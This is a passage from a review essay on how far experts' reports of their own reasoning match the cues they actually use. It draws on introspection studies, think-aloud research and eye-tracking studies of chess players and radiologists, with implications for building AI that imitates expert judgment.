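On this account, a person can name her cues correctly without introspective access to them. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of awareness, under which a report counts only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. They applied the idea to earlier studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. The weights these experts said they gave their cues differed seriously from the weights their decisions revealed, but the two were nearly always related. Nisbett and Wilson attributed this relation to training, which explicitly teaches such experts how much each cue should count. As a control, they suggested asking stockbrokers what weights a colleague uses, then checking whether those answers predict the stockbrokers' own decisions as well as their self-reports do. Morris and colleagues (2025) have since studied more broadly how well people report their own weights.

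The theory also implies that experts will be worst at reporting cues that sound like bad reasons. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to overlook the order in which they see things, the contrast with what came just before, and the absence of something they might have seen. A dermatologist who has just examined three melanomas may judge the next mole differently, but may not report their influence because earlier patients don't sound like a reason to biopsy this one. Nisbett and Wilson did not test this prediction on experts.

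### Giving reasons for a choice one did not make

Sleight of hand can lead people to give explanations that can't be accurate. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, describe experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two women from photographs and sometimes explained their choice. On certain trials the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, so participants explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. In the first study, from 2005, participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. In the next, 80 people who had four seconds to make each choice noticed 27.5%. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

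People who missed a swap still gave reasons. One said of a face they had rejected, "I like big eyes", and also praised the mouth. In the 2005 study, independent raters found explanations of swapped faces as emotional, specific and certain as explanations of faces that participants had really chosen. The later study used computer analysis to compare the wording of 163 explanations of swapped faces with 228 explanations of chosen ones, and found very few differences. A listener therefore can't tell from how detailed or confident an explanation sounds whether it describes the original choice.

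These experiments don't show that the explanations of real choices were invented too, because a true account and an invented one can use the same words. Someone who likes big eyes may have chosen one face for its eyes, and then found something to say about the eyes of the other. The participants were also laypeople making quick choices with nothing at stake. A dermatologist who decided on a biopsy and later found "no action" in the patient's notes would probably be more likely to object, although the experiments don't show how much more likely.

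### What the critics dispute

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their studies. They had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they added that their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. Others may have been right that something else mattered more, since a cue can change a decision without being its main cause. The studies also couldn't show that people are never accurate, because nobody had told the participants to watch their thinking or interrupted them while they were deciding.

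Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also thought the experiments required knowledge that participants had no way of getting. An experimenter detects an influence by comparing groups, but each participant sees only her own case. Even if position had no effect, about a quarter of the shoppers would have chosen the right-most stockings, and no shopper who chose them could tell whether she would have done so anyway.

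Smith and Miller also reanalysed the study of the job applicant, in which they believed the researchers had used inappropriate statistical tests. They found clear evidence that readers had some access to their own mental processes. Each correlation in the table compares only five pairs of averages, one for each factor, so it must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. The three low correlations between reports and actual effects are therefore too imprecise to prove that readers had no access. The averages also don't show whether any particular reader knew what had swayed her.

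Other critics accept the stocking study's result but think it measured the wrong kind of awareness. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, argued that a test of awareness should be reliable, sensitive and prompt, and should ask about the information that actually drives the decision. They doubted that a question about position meets the last requirement. Suppose a shopper examines the stockings from left to right, keeping whichever pair seems best so far and slightly favouring the pair she is currently examining. Position affects her choice only because it determines which pair she examines last. If she says that she compared the pairs and chose the one that seemed best, she has described her reasoning correctly.

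*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, makes the related argument that sceptics have confused the process of deciding, which people introspect, with the psychological causes of that process. It also argues that they wrongly equate introspection with reasoning or looking back. A shopper who explains a choice she has already made may be remembering or theorising, so if her explanation is wrong, the error may be in her memory or her theory.

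These replies defend introspection better than they defend experts' lists of cues. Position affected which pair people chose, so it was a cue they used, even if every shopper described her comparisons perfectly. Anyone who wanted to predict the shoppers' choices, or to build a machine that chose as they did, would have needed to know about position and could not have learned about it from them. The critics do show that a person may accurately report the steps of her thinking but not what influenced those steps.

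### Thinking aloud instead of explaining

If people are better at reporting steps than causes, researchers should ask them about steps. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) presents a theory of when verbal reports are accurate. According to the theory, people can report what is in short-term memory, which holds the few things they are attending to, perhaps four familiar items. Some of this information passes into long-term memory, and people can later recall part of it, with gaps and errors. If asked to report information that never entered short-term memory, they can only infer it. The theory therefore predicts that reports are accurate when people voice what they are already attending to, and unreliable when they have to work out why they did something.

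The method that follows from the theory is the think-aloud protocol, a record of what a person says while doing a task, with no request to explain or justify. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of putting thoughts into words:

- At Level 1, people voice thoughts that are already in verbal form. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in her head might say "carry the 2", "one forty four" and "seven twenty", an example from Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*.
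- At Level 2, people put something non-verbal, such as an image, into words without adding to it. Someone solving a sliding-tile puzzle might say "Move 7 up" while looking at the tile.
- At Level 3, people select, interpret or explain. A driver might have to report every hazard she sees, or a puzzle-solver might have to give a reason for each move.

The theory predicts that Level 1 leaves thinking unchanged and that Level 2 only slows it down. In one experiment, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature distinguished the correct letter in a series of slides, and 20 others worked silently. Both groups solved about the same number of problems, but those who thought aloud took about 50% longer.

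Level 3 can change the thinking itself. In an experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, people practised the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Participants who had to give a reason for every move found more efficient solutions and later did better on a harder version. A follow-up experiment found a similar reduction in moves when people gave the reasons silently to themselves, so the improvement came from looking for reasons and didn't depend on saying them aloud.

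Explaining their decisions also seems to change how professionals make them. Ericsson and Simon cite an unpublished study in which psychologists made two series of clinical judgments. During the second series, the experimenter asked some of them for more explanation whenever a case seemed to need it. These psychologists took two or three times as long as they had in silence. Statistical models fitted to one series of their judgments also predicted the other less accurately than models of the silent group's judgments did, which suggests that explaining had changed how much weight they gave each cue. If so, a researcher who asks an expert to justify each decision may get an accurate account of decisions the expert would not otherwise have made. The dermatologists who taught Chanda and colleagues' program were also working at Level 3, since they were explaining diagnoses they already knew.

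Ericsson and Simon thought their theory could also account for the studies that Nisbett and Wilson had collected. Both pairs of researchers accept that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and plan, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. But many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed asked questions that people could answer without recalling what they had thought. In one, an interviewer told participants that they had tolerated more electric shock than average and asked, "Why do you suppose you did?", which invited them to speculate. In other studies the questions came too late, or asked people how they would have behaved in different circumstances, which they could not know from memory.

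The theory can help explain a classic experiment on problem-solving. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Slightly under a third eventually said that the swinging cord had helped. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint. Those who didn't report it said that the idea had come all at once. Perhaps recognition had led them straight to the solution, leaving nothing in short-term memory to report.

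That explains why people left out the real hint, but not why some credited a false one. Maier showed some participants a weight twirling on a cord, which he had found did not help, before he gave them the useful hint. All of them said that the twirling weight had helped and denied that the swinging cord had. Nisbett and Wilson's theory would predict this, because a weight on a cord looks like a plausible source for the idea of tying a weight to a cord. The two theories are compatible here, since people whose memory contains no record of what produced an idea name a plausible source instead.

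### Harmless reports and true reports

The question researchers have tested most thoroughly is whether thinking aloud disturbs the task. In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), Mark Fox, K. Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while working with people who worked silently. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero and would account for less than 0.1% of the variation in performance. When researchers asked people to describe or explain their thoughts, performance changed, usually for the better. Any kind of speaking tended to make tasks take longer. Ericsson's theory predicted this pattern, though he was one of the researchers testing it.

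An average effect close to zero can hide effects in opposite directions. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, asked 24 students to do four kinds of task under different conditions. In one task, they chose which of two gambles had the higher expected payoff, for example a 32% chance of $6.90 (worth about $2.21) or a 54% chance of $4.30 (worth about $2.32). Thinking aloud raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points, but lowered it by 14 points when the students added three three-digit numbers in their heads.

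Ericsson and Simon's theory implied that speaking could cause trouble with the sums, because partial results fill short-term memory, but it gave no reason to expect a change with the gambles. Russo and colleagues suggest that students may have calculated more carefully because someone was listening. Only six students did each task under each condition, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The results still support Russo and colleagues' advice to include a silent comparison group instead of relying on theory to ensure that speaking does no harm.

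Russo and colleagues separate this problem, which they call reactivity, from whether a report is veridical, meaning that it accurately reflects the person's thinking. In an experiment that Ericsson and Simon mention, for example, teenagers took a reasoning test while rhythmically repeating the German word for "one" or singing "la, la". They did as well as others who silently told themselves how the figures in the test differed, but no one could have learned from their speech how they solved the problems. Fox and colleagues' correlation of −0.03 likewise shows that people who think aloud perform about as well as people who don't, but not whether they voice all their thoughts or whether the thoughts they voice are the ones that determine their answers.

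To check whether a report is true, researchers need some other record of the person's thinking, and no perfect one exists. They can instead test whether people act on what they say. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment in which participants stated the rule they were following on each trial. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would. This consistency is impressive, but the task was simple, and announcing a rule just before acting may encourage a person to follow it. That effect wouldn't apply to a doctor who judges a mole at a glance and describes its features afterward.

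Reports people give after a task are easier to fault. Russo and colleagues had some students solve problems silently and then say what they had been thinking. The table shows the average number of elementary steps students reported per sum in the addition task, by when they spoke and what they could see.

| When students reported their thinking | Elementary steps reported per sum |
|---|---|
| While adding | 3.6 |
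| Afterwards, with only their answer in view | 0.6 |
| Afterwards, with the problem in view | 5.2 |

Students who could see only their answer had apparently forgotten most of the steps. Those who could see the problem reported more steps than students who had spoken while adding, probably because they could do the sum again and describe that. Russo and colleagues had no perfect record of the students' thinking, so they couldn't rule out that students who spoke while adding had left steps out. But the comparison is worrying for medicine, where doctors often explain a diagnosis with the image still in front of them. A dermatologist can examine the mole again and describe features she didn't notice when she made the diagnosis.

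### Why practised experts have less to say

The experiments so far mostly tested people who were new to the task. Ericsson and Simon predict that practice makes reports less complete. A beginner works through a task step by step, holding each result in short-term memory while she decides what to do next. With enough practice the steps merge, and only the final result enters short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run perhaps ten times faster but leaves fewer intermediate results to inspect. So a beginner may be able to report steps that an expert can't.

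Recognition is the extreme case. People recognise a familiar face without first listing its features, and may do so in a tenth of a second or less. A dermatologist who recognises a melanoma as quickly can truthfully say that it looked like a melanoma, but she may not remember comparing its border with its colour because she never consciously did so. If someone asks which features led her to the diagnosis, she has to look again or rely on what she learned in training. Her answer may be correct, but she infers it from the same evidence that a colleague would have.

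This was a practical problem for the builders of early expert systems, programs that imitated specialists by applying rules collected from them. Robert Hoffman (1987) noted in *The Problem of Extracting the Knowledge of Experts from the Perspective of Experimental Psychology* that extracting this knowledge was widely regarded as the main bottleneck in building such a system. Interviews produced incomplete rules, perhaps because much of a specialist's skill lies in recognition. The work was also difficult because specialists know a great deal and have little time for interviews.

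Hoffman recommended watching experts at work as well as interviewing them. A researcher can withhold information that the expert normally has, limit her time, or give her an unusually hard case. These methods disrupt recognition and can force her to reason in steps that she is able to report. But she may not take the same steps under normal conditions, so a system built from them could reproduce her reasoning about rare cases while missing how she handles common ones.

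Yet Ericsson and Simon reported in 1998 that expert performers voice a good deal of planning, evaluation and reasoning when they think aloud, and concluded that experts have not made their thinking automatic. Much of the evidence comes from tasks that require deliberation, so this conclusion does not necessarily contradict what they wrote about practice in 1980. In the pioneering studies, strong chess players looked at positions from unfamiliar games and thought aloud while choosing the best next move. They compared possible moves and said what might follow from each. Other researchers have given doctors written descriptions of patients to diagnose.

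Both claims can be true of the same decision. Ericsson and Simon noted in 1980 that a chess grandmaster tends not to mention information that leads him directly to a move. His commentary can therefore explain why he preferred one candidate move to another without explaining why those two came to mind out of thirty or so legal moves. Similarly, a doctor might reason aloud about which of two diseases a patient has but be unable to say what made her think of those two. How much of her judgment she can report depends on how much of it she carries out step by step, which varies from case to case.

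### Which expert reports deserve belief

Suppose a researcher wants to know how the skin specialist from the earlier example decides which moles to biopsy. Her most credible report would be what she says aloud while deciding about a particular patient. If she murmurs "eighty, smooth edge, a bit red", the researcher has good reason to believe she noticed the patient's age and the mole's edge and colour, but if she never mentions age, the researcher can't conclude that she ignored it. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who considered a protocol (a record of what someone says while thinking aloud) "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

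A report given straight after a decision is also useful, especially if the question is open. Ericsson and Simon compare a person who says yes when asked whether she used a particular subgoal with one who mentions it unprompted while recounting her steps. The second report is better evidence, because anyone can say yes without remembering anything. The researcher should therefore ask the specialist to recount what she was thinking, rather than ask "Did you consider his age?" He should also put the photograph away first. She will forget more without it, but she will be less able to diagnose the mole again and report her new thinking instead of what she remembers.

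A dermatologist's reasons and general rules deserve less trust as descriptions of her own thinking, however confidently she states them, though they may still be accurate. Nisbett and Wilson expected university admissions officers and car mechanics to report reasonably well how much weight they give each cue, because they work with clear rules. They thought accuracy especially likely where people also receive regular feedback on whether they are following the rules. A dermatologist who receives biopsy results learns whether the mole was cancerous, but not which cue led her to suspect it. Until a researcher has compared her stated weights with her decisions, he has little reason to think that they describe her better than they describe her colleagues. An AI that matched her stated weights might be following the rules in her textbook rather than the way she actually decides.

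Even an accurate commentary leaves out how much each cue matters. The specialist can notice and mention the border, the colour and the patient's age, but base her decision on age. A system that used the same three cues but weighted them differently could still disagree with her about whom to biopsy. A researcher has to look at her decisions to learn which cue determined them.

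## Where experts look and what they say they used: eye-tracking studies

Eye tracking lets researchers check an expert's account of a judgment against a record that doesn't depend on her memory. If a dermatologist says that a mole's ragged border worried her but she never looked near it, either her account is wrong or she saw the border without looking straight at it, and it is often hard to tell which.

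### From gaze to cues

An eye tracker shines invisible infrared light at the eye and films its reflection on the eye's front surface. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019) explain in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* that the device works out where the person is looking by comparing the positions of this reflection and the centre of the pupil. The eyes jump from spot to spot across a picture three or four times a second, and the pause after each jump is called a fixation. The recording shows where each fixation fell, how long it lasted and the order in which they occurred.

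People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, so they have to look directly at anything they want to inspect closely. They also tend to look more at places they expect to be informative. If a judge spends most of her time looking at one part of a picture, it is therefore reasonable to guess that she is getting her cues there. But Brunyé and colleagues note that a person may also fixate on a spot for a long time because it is hard to make out or because they are planning where to look next.

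Gaze is stronger evidence of which cues people used when researchers also change the picture and see whether the answer changes. Few of the studies below tracked gaze, changed the picture, and asked people what they had used.

### Chess players looking for a better move

Chess suits this research because ratings measure players' skill precisely and anyone can check the best answer to a problem. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes experiments from 2008 on how a familiar idea stops experts from finding a better one. The researchers asked strong players to find the quickest checkmate in a position with two solutions. One was a "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that every good player knows, which traps a king behind its own side's pieces. The other was less familiar but took only three moves.

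All the players soon saw the smothered mate and said they were looking for a shorter one, but most didn't find it. Bilalić and colleagues then moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and everyone who had failed found the three-move mate. Weaker players saw only this altered position. The table shows the share of each group that found the shorter mate, with skill measured in standard deviations above the average chess player.

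| Players | Skill | Familiar mate available | Familiar mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | +5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | +4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | +3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | +2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | +1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | average | not tested | 0% |

The familiar solution reduced experts to roughly the level of players three standard deviations weaker, against whom they would almost never lose a game.

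To find out why, Bilalić and colleagues tracked the eyes of two new groups of Candidate Masters. Everyone who saw only the altered position found the short mate, while everyone who saw the position with both solutions missed it. The players who missed it said they had looked for a shorter mate after spotting the smothered one. But while searching, they kept looking back at the squares and pieces involved in the smothered mate and spent little time on the squares they needed for the shorter one.

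The players' statement probably described what they were trying to do accurately, but it was false about where their attention went. It was also a general summary, like a doctor's remark that she "considered the alternatives". If the players had named each move as they considered it, a kind of report Ericsson and Simon trust more, their reports might have matched their eye movements.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found limits to both the Einstellung effect and the eye-tracking method. They gave 17 experts and 17 unrated club players up to three minutes to choose the best move in each position. In one problem, a familiar attacking move in the corner of the board was good, but a move elsewhere was better. Eight experts and eight club players chose the familiar move. Both groups of eight kept looking at that corner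 until they decided, while the nine experts who found the better move gradually looked away.

In three other problems the familiar move was a blunder. No expert chose it, and players at both skill levels gradually shifted their attention away from it. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a blunder shows players their first idea won't work, while a fairly good move gives them no reason to keep searching. If so, experts should be most prone to this error when their usual method works fairly well and they have the least reason to suspect a mistake.

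Sheridan and Reingold's results also show that total looking time can't distinguish a player who is stuck on an idea from one who has moved on and is working out the consequences. The experts who found the better move made more visits to the corner than those who chose the familiar one, though each visit was shorter. Their comments suggest that some were planning how the better move would help their pieces there. This weakens the inference from the 2008 recordings somewhat, since a player looking for a faster mate may have good reasons to re-examine the squares around the king. But every player in that group missed a solution that every player in the comparison group found, so they probably weren't all exploring freely.

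When Sheridan and Reingold interviewed players afterwards, the players' accounts mostly matched their eye movements. Most said they had considered the familiar move first, and the experts' eyes had reached that corner of the board within 0.4 seconds on average. Of the eight experts who chose the familiar move, two wrongly thought it led to checkmate and the others thought it improved their position. These reports look honest and largely accurate, but they are incomplete because nobody could report that the first idea had kept them from seeing a better one. The interviewers had also outlined the corner on a picture of the board and asked about it, which made the relevant answer easy to give. They didn't ask whether players had searched for alternatives, so the study confirms the gaze pattern found in 2008 but not that it conflicts with what players said.

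### Recognising people by their bodies

The clearest conflict between the cues people report and the cues they use comes from research on identifying people. Rice and colleagues (2013), in *Unaware Person Recognition From the Body When Face Identification Fails*, used face-recognition software to choose photographs in which the face was of almost no use for identifying the person. Participants saw two photographs side by side and judged whether they showed the same person.

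In some versions, Rice and colleagues edited out the faces or the bodies. People were accurate when they saw the whole person and just as accurate when they saw only the body. When they saw only the face, they were close to chance, so the cue they used was the body.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Identifying People by Their Bodies When Faces Are No Help*, participants said afterwards that they had used the nose, face shape, ears, mouth and eyes. Their eye movements contradicted this account, because they looked relatively more at the body when it was the better guide to identity, without becoming slower or less accurate.

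This report was false. The edited pictures show that the face was nearly useless, and the gaze data show that people had adjusted to this without saying so. The error is also what Nisbett and Wilson would predict, since a face is the most plausible thing to recognise someone by. Participants may have noticed at the time how much they were relying on the body and forgotten by the end, so asking them after each pair might have produced better answers.

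The participants were college-age and had no special training. Forensic face examiners compare photographs professionally, and they outperform untrained people at matching difficult faces. *Person Recognition* (Hu, Jackson and colleagues, 2017) compared the two groups and reported qualitative differences in how they rely on the face and the body. The students' result therefore can't be assumed to apply to examiners. A face that is almost useless to a student may help an examiner, so "I used the face" could be true when an examiner says it even if it is false when a student does. To find out, researchers would need to compare examiners' statements with how their accuracy changes when the face or the body is missing.

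### Remembering where one looked

Experts sometimes say where they looked, as when a radiologist says that she checked the whole lung. Such claims are poor evidence. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes an experiment that Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe published in 2016. Observers studied a scene for three seconds and then tried to say what had changed in a new version. On a quarter of the trials, they also had to click on 12 places where they thought their eyes had just paused. Their clicks weren't random, but they were no more accurate than their guesses about where someone else would look in the same scene.

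These reports therefore fail Nisbett and Wilson's test of awareness. Someone shown a picture of an office can say she looked at the mug on the desk without remembering doing so, because she can reason that anyone would probably look at it.

In *Even if I showed you where you looked*, Kok, Aizenman and colleagues (2017) tried to make the task easier. Seventeen observers searched crowded "Where's Waldo" pictures for three seconds and then marked their fixations. On half of the trials, a bright spotlight followed their gaze during the search to show them where they were looking. The researchers measured how much circles around the reported fixations overlapped with circles around the real ones.

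| | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Chance | 21% |
| Without the spotlight | 26% |
| With the spotlight | 28% |
| Best achievable | 66% |

People scored about a ninth of the way from chance to the best achievable score without the spotlight, and about a sixth of the way with it. Since they had just watched the light move, the difficulty seems to be remembering a dozen locations rather than noticing them. This memory failure differs from the false report in Rice and colleagues' study because the observers made no claim about what had influenced a judgment.

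People who forget where they looked may still remember what they saw. Someone may remember that a mug was chipped but not that she looked at it, and a dermatologist could forget where her eyes went on a mole but correctly recall that its edge was ragged. The experiments therefore cast more doubt on people's reports of where they looked than on their reports of what they saw.

The pictures were also everyday or cartoon scenes. Wu and Wolfe say only that radiologists may have the same problem, and think it could be worse with modern scans, where a reader scrolls through hundreds of images of a single organ. An experiment by Lago and colleagues, which Wolfe (2021) discusses in *Visual Perception*, offers some support. Observers searching simulated three-dimensional breast images overestimated how much of the image they had examined, and they found more of the small targets when the researchers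 made them search for longer. If a radiologist makes the same mistake, a program that records her gaze could show her which areas she hasn't looked at, but not whether she needed to look there, because part of her skill is knowing where a tumour is unlikely to be.

### Radiologists' first impressions

Many radiologists say they can sense that a scan is abnormal before they find anything wrong. In a 2016 WBUR interview, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe said they tell him, "Sometimes when the image comes up, I just know it's bad." Wolfe and his colleagues tested whether these hunches have any basis.

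*A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) reports four experiments with a total of 49 radiologists who specialise in breast imaging. The radiologists saw each mammogram for half a second, long enough for perhaps two deliberate fixations, and rated how likely it was to be abnormal. Half of the original cases had cancer, and the researchers chose cancers that were subtle. In the experiments that used whole breasts, the radiologists also clicked on a blank outline to show where an abnormality was most likely to be.

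The radiologists' ratings were well above chance, with a d′ (a measure of performance) of about 1, where guessing gives 0. At that level, a radiologist shown one abnormal and one normal mammogram should pick the abnormal one about 76% of the time. But they could not say where the problem was. In the first experiment, 21% of their clicks landed on the abnormal region, compared with 18% expected from random clicks. They were no better at finding the spot when they were more confident that a case was abnormal.

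So what were they responding to? Evans and colleagues tested several possibilities by changing the pictures:

- A difference between the two breasts might have been the cue. Pairing breasts from different women made radiologists less accurate but still left them above chance, and they could do the task with only one breast in view.
- They might have glimpsed the tumour without being able to place it. But they could also tell normal breasts from the healthy breast of a woman who had cancer in the other one. Their d′ there was 0.59, which corresponds to picking correctly about 66% of the time.
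- Dense breast tissue, a known risk factor, might have driven their ratings. Other radiologists' density scores for the same images had almost no correlation with the ratings, though Evans and colleagues accept that a larger study might find one.

The remaining explanation is that radiologists respond to some property of the tissue's fine texture, spread across both breasts. They appear to learn to detect it through experience, because untrained people performed at chance in an earlier experiment. *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) tested 23 radiologists on older mammograms of women who had been told their scans were normal and later developed cancer. Wu and Wolfe report that radiologists performed above chance even on older scans with no localised sign of disease.

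"I just know it's bad" is therefore a true but incomplete report. The radiologist has detected something, and she doesn't invent a cue to explain it. The risk is that once she has searched the scan and found a small mass, she will naturally give the mass as her reason, and her written report will omit the texture that made her suspicious. Evans and colleagues didn't ask for reasons, so their study doesn't show how often this happens.

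The result complicates the demand that AI reason as experts do. Suppose a program flags a woman's left breast because of the texture of her right one. Most radiologists would find this reasoning foreign, and the cue isn't among the textbook signs, although radiologists appear to use it themselves. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* (2023) reports that software measurements of a whole image can predict radiologists' first impressions. Software may be needed to describe this cue, since radiologists can't describe it themselves.

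The signal is too weak to diagnose anyone. Half of Evans and colleagues' cases had cancer, but fewer than one in a hundred women who have a screening mammogram do, so acting on hunches would mean recalling a great many healthy women. More time doesn't seem to strengthen the signal. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) compared half-second views with unlimited ones and found no consistent difference in performance.

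Radiologists often disagree with each other, and with their own earlier ratings, about which scans look abnormal. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (2023), 39 radiologists gave half-second impressions of the same mammograms on two occasions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, only 13 of them agreed with their own earlier ratings at a level of 0.6 or more, and agreement between radiologists was 0.31. Anyone who wanted an AI to match a radiologist's first impressions would have to choose which radiologist to match and which of that radiologist's ratings to use.

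### Abnormalities that radiologists looked at and missed

Radiologists can miss an abnormality they are looking straight at, or detect one outside their direct gaze. In the 1970s, Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and colleagues recorded radiologists' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. They grouped the missed nodules by how long the radiologists had looked at them.

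| Type of miss | What the eyes did | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search error | Never fixated on the nodule | 30% |
| Recognition error | Fixated on it briefly | 25% |
| Decision error | Fixated on it for longer, or repeatedly | 45% |

So in about 70% of the misses, the radiologist had looked at the nodule. The distinction between the last two types is less certain. Kundel and Nodine assumed that anyone who looked for more than 0.6 seconds had recognised the nodule as worth considering and then decided wrongly. Brunyé and colleagues point out that people also look for a long time at things they can't make out. In one study of chest X-rays, radiologists looked longer at healthy spots that they wrongly reported as abnormal than at real abnormalities that they reported correctly.

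In a well-known experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), 24 radiologists searched stacks of lung scans for nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last stack, and 20 of the radiologists didn't notice it. Wu and Wolfe report that these 20 spent an average of nearly six seconds on the five images containing the gorilla and looked directly at it for about a third of a second.

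A radiologist who said she had seen nothing strange was probably telling the truth about what she had recognised. The experiment shows that she failed to recognise the gorilla, not that she misreported or forgot it. An analyst who saw only the recording of her gaze might assume that she had noticed it, so a gaze record can overstate what she knew. Several radiologists have objected that gorillas don't occur in lungs, so the result may exaggerate how often radiologists overlook real disease. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) found five radiology papers on the subject, some of which used clinically important findings, such as a large breast mass.

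*Seeing isn't necessarily believing* (Fawver, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 21 radiologists wore eye-tracking glasses while dictating their findings on 16 X-rays of bones and joints. The abnormalities were real, but for some cases the researchers replaced the patient's history with one that pointed towards a wrong diagnosis. Accuracy fell by about 40% among both experienced and less experienced radiologists. For most of the wrong diagnoses, the radiologist had looked at the abnormality for more than a second.

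The radiologists clearly used the patient's history, because their diagnoses got worse when the researchers changed it. Their gaze at the X-ray gave little sign of this, and an analyst who saw only the gaze data would have concluded that they were relying on the abnormality. Gaze also didn't explain skill, since experienced radiologists were more accurate but didn't look at the images in a systematically different way.

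Fawver and colleagues studied dictated findings, which describe what is in the image, and did not show that the radiologists misreported their reasons. But a dictation that lists only what is visible in the bone is an incomplete record of how the radiologist reached her diagnosis. Such dictations are a natural source of expert reasoning for an AI program to imitate, and the program would learn to cite the bone when the patient's history had decided the diagnosis.

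Sheridan and Reingold suggest that something like the chess players' fixation on a first idea may explain another error in radiology, in which finding one abnormality makes doctors less likely to report a second. The eye-tracking evidence is mixed. In one study of chest X-rays that Wu and Wolfe describe, very few of these misses happened because the radiologist hadn't looked at the second abnormality. In 58% of them, the radiologist had looked at it for some time and decided not to report it, whereas the chess players hadn't looked in the right place.

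### What a fixation cannot show

Where experts look is uncertain evidence of what information they use. *The role of eye movements and covert shifts of attention* (2026) discusses people's tendency to look back at the empty spot where something used to be while trying to remember it. Psychologists disagree about whether this helps memory or is just a by-product of remembering. In either case, a doctor whose eyes return to a blank corner of the screen may be thinking about a scan she saw there a minute ago.

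On average, gaze has some connection with what people later say. In *Fixation duration on natural scenes is explained by memory encoding* (2026), people looked at photographs and then described them. Their fixations averaged 293 milliseconds on things they later mentioned and 269 milliseconds on things nobody mentioned. Things mentioned only by other people got no more time than things nobody mentioned, so the extra time was specific to the person who later mentioned the item. But the participants were describing ordinary scenes, and it took nearly 87,000 fixations to measure a 24-millisecond difference. That difference is too small to tell from a single fixation whether a person will mention what she is looking at.

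People can also take in a cue without looking at it. In an early experiment on chest X-rays, observers saw each film for 0.3 seconds, about the length of one fixation. They still detected half as many nodules 5 degrees away from where they were looking, about five centimetres on a screen at arm's length, as when they looked straight at them. Attention can also move faster than the eyes, so a radiologist may find a nodule before she looks at it and then look only to confirm her suspicion.

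How much an expert has "seen" depends on how large an area the researcher counts around each fixation. Wu and Wolfe cite a study in which radiologists searched on average only 26% of the lung tissue in a scan, yet that portion contained 75% of the nodules. Counting a larger area around each fixation would raise both figures. The right area depends on the target's size and the clutter around it, so Wu and Wolfe put more trust in comparisons, such as whether people look at more of an image in one condition than in another.

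A missing fixation is therefore stronger evidence against some reports than others. Suppose the skin specialist from the earlier example says she considered the patient's age, which appears only in small print at the top of his notes. If her eyes never reached that line and she had no other way of learning his age, her report is almost certainly false. But if she says she considered the mole's colour, the lack of a direct look proves little, because a patch of colour is easy to see while looking a few centimetres to the side. The eye-tracking record also misses anything she learned before it began. If she had met the patient in the waiting room, she would know roughly how old he was without looking at the notes.

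A fixation also doesn't show which property of the spot mattered. The specialist's border and colour cues are in almost the same place, so if she looks at the edge of a mole for two seconds, she may be judging how ragged it is, how the colour changes there, or both. The problem is harder with mammograms, because the texture that gives radiologists their hunch is spread across the whole image. Rice and colleagues avoided most of this problem because a face and a body are in different places.

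Brunyé and colleagues recommend combining eye tracking with thinking aloud or with notes that doctors make on the image, so that when a doctor looks at a feature for a long time, the researcher also has her account of what she saw there. Her account would help show whether she recognised the feature, but the researcher would still have to rely on it to learn which property she was judging, because eye tracking can't show that. To test her account, the researcher would have to smooth the mole's border without changing its colour and see whether she still wanted a biopsy.

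## The weights experts state and the weights their decisions reveal: statistical models of judgment

Researchers can tell whether a dermatologist cared about a mole's border or its colour from her decisions, if they have enough of them, but not from her gaze. The method, called policy capturing, fits a statistical model to the decisions to estimate how much weight she gives each cue. Psychologists have used it for decades to check people's accounts of their own judgments, and have usually found the accounts only moderately accurate. A large 2025 study found much better self-knowledge, though in laypeople.

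### How policy capturing works

Suppose researchers want to know how the skin specialist from the earlier example chooses which moles to biopsy. They could proceed in four steps:

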